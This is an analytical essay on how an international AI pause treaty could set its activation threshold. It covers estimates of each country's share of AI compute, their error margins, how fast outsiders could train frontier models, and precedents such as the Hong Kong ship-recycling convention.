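Analysts can use customs records to estimate where the chips went by applying the Montreal Protocol's formula (production plus imports minus exports) and adding up the results over several years. This works only if customs categories reveal what is inside a shipment. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) explains that trade data classify the finished product, so an imported car is recorded as a car, with no separate entry for its wheels. An AI server is likewise recorded as a server, and the analyst has to infer from its price which chips it probably contains.

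Many chips also cross more than one border. Mexico assembles servers and sends 93.9 percent of its server exports to the United States, according to S&P Global (2026). Its imports from Taiwan rose by 146 percent in the year to June 2026. An analyst who added up arrivals would count the same Taiwanese chip twice, once in Mexico and again in Texas. Subtracting Mexico's exports removes the double count if Mexico records them.

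Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the formula uses each country's own records, it counts $3.2 billion of servers in both countries, and if it uses only Malaysia's records, it counts those servers only in Malaysia. Smuggling would explain the discrepancy, but neither country's records prove that the servers contained restricted chips.

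Some chips sold to Malaysia have certainly ended up in China. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the serial numbers of a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The sale was legal and Gigabyte had the export permits, so its sales records would have wrongly placed the rack in Malaysia.

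Trade records that name the chip are more reliable, but they show very little rerouting. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips routed through Southeast Asia and India, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian discrepancy.

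### Counting from above

A third approach is to estimate the number of chips in a data centre from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The equipment indicates how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method, along with company disclosures and data on chip supply, to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

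The largest error comes from the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent needs about 2.1 kilowatts, because Huawei's chips are inefficient. Epoch AI's January estimate for the whole world is 15 million H100-equivalents using 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. An analyst who wrongly assumed average chips at Horinger would report about 255,000 H100-equivalents, three times Epoch's estimate for the site. Analysts can also easily confuse the power drawn by the chips with the power drawn by the whole data centre, which Epoch notes is typically about twice as much.

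Satellites are best at checking a claim about a known site. If Arden declares a data centre with a million H100-equivalents and satellite images show enough cooling for only a tenth of that, the declaration is false. Satellites are less useful for estimating a national total, because someone must first find every site, including small ones and those inside ordinary buildings.

### How much compute does China have?

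China has chips that it made, bought legally, smuggled in or rents abroad, and the error is different for each.

China's domestic chip production is uncertain, but it currently has little effect on world shares of AI compute. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose estimate Feith reports, puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American production. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* seems to assume even less, since it claims that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. These estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, but the gap between the Institute for Progress's low and high figures is only about 1.4 percent of a year's American production.

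Analysts can check estimates of Huawei's chip output against the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many chips it can finish. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much as Nvidia. So a hidden Chinese factory does not yet seriously threaten the accuracy of a trigger, though it could if domestic memory production grows.

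Smuggling is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two calculations:

- The diversion calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of this. Epoch reduces the figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then scales it up for cases that nobody has detected. The median result is 530,000.
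- The resale calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers and anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then adds chips that never pass through a dealer. The median result is 700,000.

The detection rate matters most in the diversion calculation. Epoch assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. The same list of known cases implies eight times as much smuggling at 10 percent as at 80 percent. Epoch bases its assumption partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Tax evasion is a loose guide to chip smuggling, but it is hard to think of a much better one.

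Other groups have reached figures similar to Epoch's, but the three estimates share assumptions and could all be wrong in the same direction. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch copied parts of the CNAS model for its resale calculation. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models.

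New evidence can still change these estimates. A later investigation by The Information alleged that one network had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify this. Some of the chips may already be in Epoch's list, which includes a company that the investigation linked to the network.

Rented compute accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates actual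 use, but for only five developers. A trigger that counts chips by host and owner does not need rental data.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Chips by location, from customs and production data, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI | Chips made, legally bought or smuggled in, end of 2025 | Not estimated | About 5.5% without smuggled chips, 8.5% with them |
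| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus rented foreign chips | Not estimated | 14% (range 9–24%) |

The percentages in the last two rows follow from the published totals. Epoch's figures imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk compares its estimate with a world stock of 20 million.

Estimates also depend on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on owners but measures China's share in gigawatts, and gets about 11 percent. Inefficient chips raise a country's share of power above its share of computation, so a treaty that used electricity as a substitute for compute would give China too much weight.

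### Which errors cancel?

A share is one total divided by another, so an error that changes every country's total by the same percentage cancels out. Suppose analysts estimate that a coalition has 78 units of compute and outsiders have 22. If they have overestimated everyone's chips by 20 percent, the true figures are 65 and 18.3, and the coalition's share is still 78 percent. Using too low a price for a chip that members and outsiders bought in the same proportions would cause this kind of error. Similarly, the 10 to 20 percent coverage in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would not distort the shares if it were the same in every country.

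Errors do not cancel when members and outsiders own different chips. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their maximum 8-bit speed, which ignores differences in memory and software. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance. If Huawei chips counted for 10 of the outsiders' 22 units but performed like only 7, the coalition's real share would be 80.4 percent instead of 78.

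Smuggling chips from one member to another doesn't change the coalition's total. This is another advantage of requiring both the United States and China to ratify. If China is outside the coalition, each chip smuggled there from the United States lowers the members' true total and raises the outsiders'. For example, if the table puts the coalition at 78 percent but smugglers have moved 3 percent of the world's chips from members to outsiders, the true share is 75 percent.

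Chips missing from every record distort the estimate slightly less, because they increase the world total without reducing the members' holdings. If outsiders have secretly made chips equal to 3 percent of the recorded stock, the members' share falls from 78 to 75.7 percent. Undeclared chips are still the most dangerous source of error for early signers, because they disproportionately belong to actors with a reason to hide them. A coalition's share is therefore more likely to be overstated than understated.

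Epoch has included smuggled chips in its ownership estimates since 30 April 2026, so the remaining error is in the size of that adjustment. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world stock, with a range of 1.3 to 7.3 percent. The estimated share of a coalition without China could therefore be more than 4 points too high because of smuggling, but it is unlikely to be more than 2 points too low.

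### What an error of four points does to a 75 percent trigger

Suppose the pause starts once the states that have ratified the treaty hold 75 percent of the world's AI compute. The best estimate of their share is 78 percent, with a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) of 4 points. The estimate is therefore 3 points, or 0.75 standard errors, above the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the share, the chance that the true share exceeds 75 percent is about 77 percent. Relying on this estimate would thus carry nearly a one in four chance of starting the pause too early.

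For 95 percent confidence that the true share exceeds the threshold, the estimate would have to be 1.645 standard errors above it, or about 81.6 percent. A smaller standard error would reduce this margin.

| Standard error | Chance that the true share exceeds 75% when the estimate is 78% | Estimate needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 99.9% | 76.6% |
| 2 points | 93% | 78.3% |
| 4 points | 77% | 81.6% |
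| 6 points | 69% | 84.9% |

An error of four percentage points is an assumption, but it is reasonable for current public data because Epoch's April 2026 correction could alone have changed a coalition's share by almost that much. With an error that large, negotiating over whether to set the threshold at 75 or 77 percent would be pointless, since no available measurement could distinguish between those shares.

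The bell curve leaves out consistent error in one direction. If smuggled chips held by outsiders account for 3 of the 78 percentage points, the chance that the coalition has passed 75 percent falls from 77 to 50 percent. Measuring the other chips more accurately would make this worse, because the signatories would be more confident in a figure that was still 3 points too high. They should subtract a cautious estimate of hidden chips before applying the margin for ordinary error.

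Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch calculates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. At that rate, a year-old table covers about 38 percent of today's capacity. If a coalition had 78 percent of the older capacity but received only 70 percent of the new capacity, its current share would be about 73 percent and it would no longer meet the condition. Even the newest chips are hard to assign to a country. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. These chips would appear in sales figures but not in a count of working chips, and they amount to nearly as much compute as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

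### What could inspectors add before the treaty is in force?

The ratifying states' share of AI compute can be calculated without knowing where other states keep their chips. This matters because states that have not ratified have no duty to allow inspections of their data centres before the trigger is met. Ratifying states can declare their chips and open their sites to inspection, which gives the members' total. The world total can come from the few chip makers. Dividing the members' total by the world total gives the share.

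Suppose inspectors know the members' total exactly and the world total has an error of 5 percent. An estimated share of 78 percent then has a standard error of about 3.9 points, almost the same as in the example. If opening the chip makers' sales records reduced the error in the world total to 2 percent, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points. An estimate of 77.6 percent, instead of 81.6 percent, would then be enough for 95 percent confidence.

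A declaration would have to list serial numbers so that inspectors could compare it with the makers' records. Nvidia has done something similar at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press reports cited by Epoch say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The comparison did not establish where the other roughly 50,000 had gone.

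Inspectors could check a state's declared list of chips by examining a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 percent chance of discovering at least one missing chip. This would help catch a state that declares chips it does not have, but it would not find chips left off the list. Inspectors would need chipmakers' records, satellite images and electricity data to find those.

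Governments could start collecting this information before any treaty exists. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose who buys its chips in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post. His request suggests that some governments could not yet accurately declare the AI compute in their countries, even if they wanted to.

Researchers are also studying how to check a chip's location remotely. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in this as a way to detect smuggling. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server.

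Location checks would show that chips listed in Malaysia were still there, but if a chip stopped responding, they would not show whether it had been smuggled, broken or unplugged. The checks could still improve the trigger if the treaty counted only chips that responded or that inspectors had seen. Members' totals would then exclude any chips they could not account for, which is safer than starting a pause while those chips are running somewhere else.

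## How much compute can be left outside a pause?

The right threshold depends on what outsiders could do with the chips they keep. The simplest measure is how long they would need to train a frontier model:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The assumed speed of each is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves in practice, and 40 percent is a reasonable guess. The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

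If outsiders hold 2 percent of this stock and can use it together, they have 400,000 chips, which perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. They would finish the run in about 36 days. With 0.1 percent of the stock, they would have 20,000 chips and need about two years. Two percent of the stock is about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

Outsiders could probably go faster than this. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes major laboratories now widely use for training. Using 8-bit numbers would halve both times if utilisation stayed the same. The stock of chips has also grown. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, 20 million chips would have grown to about 50 million by the end of 2026. But chips take time to install. Perhaps only 16 million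 of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, which would lengthen the 36 days to 45.

| Share of compute inside the pause | Outsiders' training time, stock of 20 million | Outsiders' training time, stock of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39 hours | 15 hours |
| Two-thirds | 52 hours | 21 hours |
| 90% | 7 days | 3 days |
| 98% | 36 days | 2 weeks |
| 99.9% | 2 years | 9½ months |

The first two rows use the thresholds of the Kyoto and Montreal protocols. Nobody could train a frontier model in 15 hours, because many training steps have to run one after another. The short times mean only that a lack of chips would not hold outsiders back.

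Thresholds of 55 percent and two-thirds made sense for environmental treaties because the damage grows with the amount emitted. If a third of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals stays outside the treaty, the parties' cuts still prevent much of the harm. But even a fiftieth of the world's chips can train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A fixed percentage threshold therefore becomes less safe as the world's stock of chips grows.

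### Being overtaken, or being endangered

Suppose Arden mainly fears that an outsider will overtake the countries that paused. The parties can resume training if they see a rival catching up, so they can tolerate outside compute as long as the rival's run would take longer than their response. To get six months' warning of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, they can leave outsiders no more than about 79,000 chips, or 0.4 percent of 20 million. The limit rises with the parties' lead. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the parties stopped only after runs of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, outsiders could have 790,000 chips and would still need six months to match them.

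Now suppose Arden fears that anyone will build a dangerous system. The parties' lead gives no protection against this, and resuming training would only add another dangerous project. The limit on outside compute then depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* discusses a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues defend a low ceiling partly because of this uncertainty. They also note that some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, needed only slightly more than this ceiling. Outsiders with 400,000 chips would reach it in under two hours, and outsiders with 20,000 chips in a day and a half. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would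 need about five years.

MIRI's ceiling is deliberately cautious. But even if the danger began only at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for a pause to hold for ten years, outsiders could have only about 4,000 chips between them, or 0.02 percent of the stock, and fewer if algorithms improved. No participation threshold can realistically come that close to 100 percent. A high threshold can keep outsiders from overtaking the parties for a while, but the parties would also have to act against outsiders to stop every dangerous project.

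### What would make outsiders slower or faster?

The calculation treats all outside chips as one cluster. If twenty outside countries have 20,000 chips each, they hold 2 percent of the stock between them, but each would need at least about two years to finish the run alone. This division offers less protection as single sites grow. Epoch AI finds that the record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. One site of 300,000 could do the run in 48 days. A developer could also rent chips in several countries and link them, though the run would be slower. The parties should therefore estimate how large a pool outsiders could plausibly assemble, and count states together if they are allied or use the same cloud provider.

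Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate, and a pessimistic rate of a factor of six a year, to runs that start later in the pause and aim at the same capability.

| Run starts | 400,000 chips, 3× a year | 20,000 chips, 3× a year | 400,000 chips, 6× a year | 20,000 chips, 6× a year |
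|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 36 days | 2 years | 36 days | 2 years |
| After 1 year | 12 days | 8 months | 6 days | 4 months |
| After 2 years | 4 days | 80 days | 1 day | 20 days |
| After 3 years | 32 hours | 27 days | 4 hours | 3 days |

The outsider with 20,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting before it starts training. At threefold progress, it could wait eight and a half months, train for eleven, and finish about 19 months after the pause began, instead of 24 if it started training immediately. At sixfold progress, it would finish in about 15 months.

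If progress continued at threefold a year for nearly ten years, a single H100 could do the equivalent of the Grok 4 training run in a year. Ordinary computers could do the same soon after, since an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI. The trend would probably end before then, partly because large models need more memory than one chip has. A pause would also slow it, since much of the progress has come from the companies that would have to stop. Threefold a year is probably too high an estimate for outsiders cut off from those companies' research, but about right if researchers in the member states keep publishing.

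Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would shorten the two-year run to 100 days, perhaps with little warning.

Developers do not spend all their compute on one training run, which slows them down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If an outsider with 400,000 chips likewise used half of them for research, and a quarter of that half for the final run, the run would take nine and a half months instead of 36 days. The parties shouldn't count on this delay, because a government that wanted to overtake them would not have to budget like a company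 with customers. It could use the chips that would have served customers, and it could skip many of the experiments by copying published methods.

New chips would quickly shorten the time an outsider needs for a training run. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown. If an outsider's holdings grow as fast as the world's stock, 20,000 chips become 52,000 after a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient in that year, a run started then would take three months instead of two years.

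If outsiders can't buy new chips, their old ones will wear out, but too slowly to make much difference. AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. If outsiders lost a fifth of their chips each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, their effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year. They would have to lose two-thirds of their chips each year to stop that growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips drop out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release. That happens because better chips replace them, so an outsider with nothing better to buy would keep using them.

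Open-weight models are trained models that anyone can download. In cyber capabilities, the best of them are only six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An outsider could train one of these further. If this saved nine-tenths of the work, the two-year run would take 72 days. This is one reason to limit post-training, the further training done after a model's initial run. MIRI would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP, but an outsider with 20,000 chips could do that much in three and a half hours.

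The least predictable complication is that AI systems may take over AI research. Epoch AI finds that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. Spending is a poor measure of discoveries, but if agents raised the yearly factor of algorithmic progress from three to six, an outsider would move from the left half of the table above to the right half. Running agents is inference, so a pause on training alone would not prevent this. If the parties had stopped their own research and outsiders had set thousands of agents to work on algorithms, the parties might fall behind even without a large training run anywhere.

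### How much time would a partial pause gain?

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, and that a pause that also included China but lacked global enforcement would gain a couple of years. They base these estimates on how far rivals' models lag behind, and add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

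Epoch AI's customs data imply that about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. On a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 3.6 million, enough to do the Grok 4 run in four days if one developer could use them all. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain these countries' lag of a couple of years. The main obstacles must be a lack of expertise and money, and chips that are already busy and split among many owners. Experts can move, and a pause would leave many American and Chinese researchers looking for work. But followers learn from the leaders' models, so they might slow down when the leaders stop. The estimate of a couple of years could therefore be too high or too low.

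Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a larger coalition, of China and all the members of NATO, that caps the computation used in training. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. To work out separately how much notice a party should give before withdrawing, Finke supposes that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre is about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, so that the parties are free to train again by the time the outsider's data centre is ready. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had shorter notice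 periods.

This derivation doesn't use the seven-month lead or the outsider's training time. The training time gives the parties some slack (36 days with 400,000 chips). But the notice period works only if the parties detect the construction when it begins. If they discover it two months later, they are still bound for two months after the data centre opens. An outsider that already has a suitable data centre, or seizes one, doesn't have to build anything.

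Finke also considers whether treaty law would release the parties anyway. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that the most likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. This protection seems weak, because the article applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and parties that adopted an activation condition because outsiders might catch up plainly foresaw this one. The change must also radically transform the obligations that remain, whereas a rival's progress puts the pausing parties at a greater disadvantage without altering what they must do. An explicit withdrawal clause would be safer for Arden.

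MIRI would make leaving much slower. Under its draft, a withdrawing state has to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and MIRI explains that the coalition can still act against it afterwards if it races towards superintelligence. A quick exit helps a state that might be overtaken, whereas a slow one helps everyone else if the departing state is the danger.

### Can a pause work without everyone?

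Finke assumes that the parties cannot reliably prevent or predict growth in outsiders' compute. MIRI assumes they can, and therefore argues that partial adoption can work. It concedes that some risk would remain without global coverage, since one reckless project anywhere would be enough to cause a disaster. But it thinks a coalition could slow such a project, detect it easily and, if necessary, stop it by force.

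The coalition would start by recruiting more countries. Besides offering access to computing clusters and threatening sanctions, it would help poorer members pay for monitoring and ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. On the figures above, a pause with only the United States and China leaves 18 percent of compute outside, and more than 99 percent of that would have to come under control to reduce the outside share to 0.1 percent of the world's stock. "Partial adoption" in MIRI's argument therefore has to mean that many countries may stay out only if together they have very few of the world's chips.

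The next measure is to deny outsiders new chips and the machines to make them, which is possible because the supply chain is narrow. American export controls are the closest thing to a test of this. Epoch AI's low estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the Grok 4 training run in about 50 days. A coalition that included China would surely do better, because China, the biggest buyer of smuggled chips, would have a duty to stop the trade. But the improvement would have to be large, since the 20,000 chips in the two-year example are only 7 percent of that low estimate.

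Members would also gather their own chips in declared facilities and verify what the chips were doing. This would guard against members who cheat and outsiders who rent chips remotely. Without such checks, an outsider that secretly rented 1 percent of a 20-million-chip stock could finish the run in about ten weeks.

Even if these measures worked perfectly from the first day, they would not stop algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, an outsider with 20,000 ageing chips and no new ones could do the two-year run in about four months if it started after two years, and in less than two months if it started after three. MIRI thinks that outsiders with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. This is plausible only if they have to do most of the research themselves, so the argument depends on controlling what people know.

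MIRI would make it illegal for a member's citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or publish banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move to safer work. This is easier because few people can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands according to Scher and colleagues. But MIRI warns that even a few of them could make a disproportionate difference to an outside project. Ideas are also harder to control than chips, which are heavy and have serial numbers, because researchers can carry the important ones in their heads.

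The last measure is force against a project credibly moving towards superintelligence. Members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware, and in extreme cases to destroying it. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway, so sanctions alone may not be enough. Iran's programme was repeatedly sabotaged, which is closer to what MIRI has in mind, but attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. MIRI acknowledges that members with their own chips may abandon the pause and join the race if they are not certain they can stop an outside project.

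Chip denial and monitoring could therefore hold off outsiders who start with very little compute for a year or two. Beyond that, MIRI's argument depends on the research ban and a willingness to use force, which are the hardest parts to agree on and verify. Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they warn in the version published in July 2026 that advances in AI could weaken it.

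An activation condition should not rely on measures that begin only after it is met. If export controls and inspections are already working when the last state ratifies, the parties could perhaps leave 1 or 2 percent of the world's compute outside the pause, provided it is split among many owners. Without those measures, even half a percent may be too much. Public estimates of a coalition's share have an error of perhaps four percentage points, so they cannot show whether the outside share is below either limit. Counting the outsiders' chips directly would be more precise. If analysts estimate that 400,000 chips are outside and are wrong by half, the error is 200,000 chips, or only one percentage point of a world stock of 20 million.

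## How can several conditions be combined?

No single condition deals with the leading countries, the chips outsiders already have, and the chips they could buy later. Negotiators will probably want several conditions, which they can combine in different ways.

A pause that requires every condition starts when the last one is met, while a pause that requires only one can start as soon as the easiest is met. For example, if the treaty required ratification either by fifty states or by states holding 75 percent of the world's AI compute, fifty states without data centres could start the pause, and the compute threshold would not protect the parties. Alternative conditions are safe only if each would be sufficient alone. A treaty could accept either ratification by a chip-making country or the presence of inspectors in its factories, if each gave the parties the same control over its chips.

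A treaty could also combine the quantities into a score, such as the average of a coalition's shares of AI compute, advanced chip production and UN membership. Suppose the United States has 75 percent of compute, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, roughly as in the supercomputer count by Pilz and colleagues, and that China makes 2 percent of advanced chips. Every country except China would then score about 94 out of 100. The United States, China and the main chip-making states might score only 66, because they make up a small share of UN members. Any threshold low enough for the smaller group to start a pause would therefore also let the larger group start one without China.

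Commodity agreements avoid this kind of trade-off by setting separate thresholds for exporters and importers. The United Nations handbook cites the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001, which needed at least five exporting countries with 80 percent of listed exports, and importing countries with 60 percent of listed imports, so extra importers could not make up for missing exporters. But five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 had never definitively entered into force when the handbook appeared, and governments had to rely on provisional arrangements.

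### Fifteen states, enough ships and enough scrapyards

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets safety and environmental rules for scrapping old ships. Its text, in CIL's *2009 Hong Kong International Convention for the Safe and Environmentally Sound Recycling*, provides for entry into force 24 months after three conditions hold together:

- At least 15 states have joined.
- Their merchant fleets make up at least 40 percent of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of the size of ships.
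- Their yearly capacity to recycle ships is at least 3 percent of the tonnage of their own fleets. Each state's capacity is the most it recycled in any of the previous ten years.

The text does not explain these conditions, but their purposes are fairly easy to infer. A minimum number of states is usually meant to ensure broad acceptance. The tonnage condition kept the rules from taking effect while they covered only a handful of ships. The recycling condition probably ensured that shipowners would have somewhere to scrap their ships, since a ship registered in a member state may use only an approved yard, as Lloyd's Register's *Bangladesh puts sub-continent on notice* (2023) explains. Three percent a year is about what a fleet of constant size needs if its ships last 33 years.

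Five years after its adoption, the convention had three parties, Norway, France and the Republic of the Congo. They had about 2 percent of the world's tonnage and almost no recycling capacity, according to *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014), a note from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The target of 40 percent of world tonnage also rose as the world's fleet grew, from 417 million gross tons in 2011 to 574 million in 2020.

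IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) records that 17 states, with 29.77 percent of world tonnage, had joined the treaty by September 2021. Their recycling capacity was about 3.3 percent of their fleets, so only the tonnage condition was unmet. But if countries with many ships and no scrapyards had supplied the missing tonnage, recycling capacity would have fallen to about 2.4 percent of the combined fleets, too low to meet the recycling condition.

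This may have kept out Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registers and hardly any recycling capacity. Lloyd's Register reports that a well-informed commentator told a conference in 2019 that Liberia had long supported the convention but held back because its tonnage could hinder entry into force. Liberia and Bangladesh, one of the largest ship-recycling countries, both joined on 26 June 2023. The convention then had 22 parties with 45.81 percent of world tonnage and a recycling ratio of 3.31 percent, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023). It took effect on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption.

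A pause treaty should avoid activation conditions that a new ratification can undo. Suppose the pause could start only if there were one trained inspector for every 50,000 chips in member states. Ten inspectors would be enough for members with 400,000 chips. If a country with 5 million chips and 20 inspectors then joined, there would be only one inspector for every 180,000 chips. The condition would no longer be met, so the most valuable ratification so far would have prevented the pause. Requiring a fixed number of inspectors would avoid this.

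The long wait also caused problems. DNV's *Hong Kong Recycling Convention ratified, entering into force in 2025* notes that the European Union passed its own ship-recycling regulation, in force from December 2013, because ratification was taking so long. In *Hong Kong Convention on Ship Recycling to enter into force in 2025*, the barrister James Turner (2023) called the criteria "unusually stringent" and expected owners of old ships to go on facing contradictory rules. Sixteen years of unsafe scrapyards did not make a later agreement impossible, but an AI pause that began after sixteen more years of development might come too late.

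### Indispensable without being named

By 2023 the Hong Kong Convention could hardly take effect without Bangladesh, although its text does not name the country. In 2014 any two of India, Bangladesh, China and Pakistan would have supplied enough recycling capacity, as would India and Turkey. India and Turkey later joined, but the required capacity grew with the fleet. China stopped importing foreign ships for scrapping in 2019, and Pakistan was not ready to ratify, according to Ahmed (2025), in *Bangladesh Can Redefine the Standards for Ship Recycling*. Ahmed, a law professor who has advised on Bangladesh's ship-recycling rules, argues that without Bangladesh the convention might not have taken effect for decades. That is probably too strong, since Pakistan was a party by the time the convention took effect, though the fixed starting date may have encouraged it to join.

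Ahmed believes that Bangladesh could have demanded EU recognition of its yards or money for waste facilities, but did not use this leverage. It did get some help from Norway, which had spent about $4 million since 2015 on a project that trained shipyard workers and prepared Bangladesh's accession. The IMO's Secretary-General credited the project with making the accession possible. A large AI power would presumably ask for more.

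A percentage threshold creates the same kind of implicit veto. If a state has s percent of the world's compute, all other states together have 100 − s percent, so any higher threshold can't be met without that state. If the United States has 75 percent, China 15 percent and all other states 10 percent, any threshold above 25 percent requires the United States, and any threshold above 85 percent requires China. Those two can meet a threshold of up to 90 percent alone, but a threshold of 95 percent also requires states with at least half of the remaining compute.

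High thresholds can also give vetoes to smaller AI powers. At a 95 percent threshold, any state with more than 5 percent of the world's compute can block the pause. Since all countries except the United States and China together hold only 10 percent, at most one other state could have such a veto. At 98 percent, up to four could, and at 99.5 percent, up to nineteen. Smaller holders can also block the pause together, for instance if several Gulf states stay out as a group.

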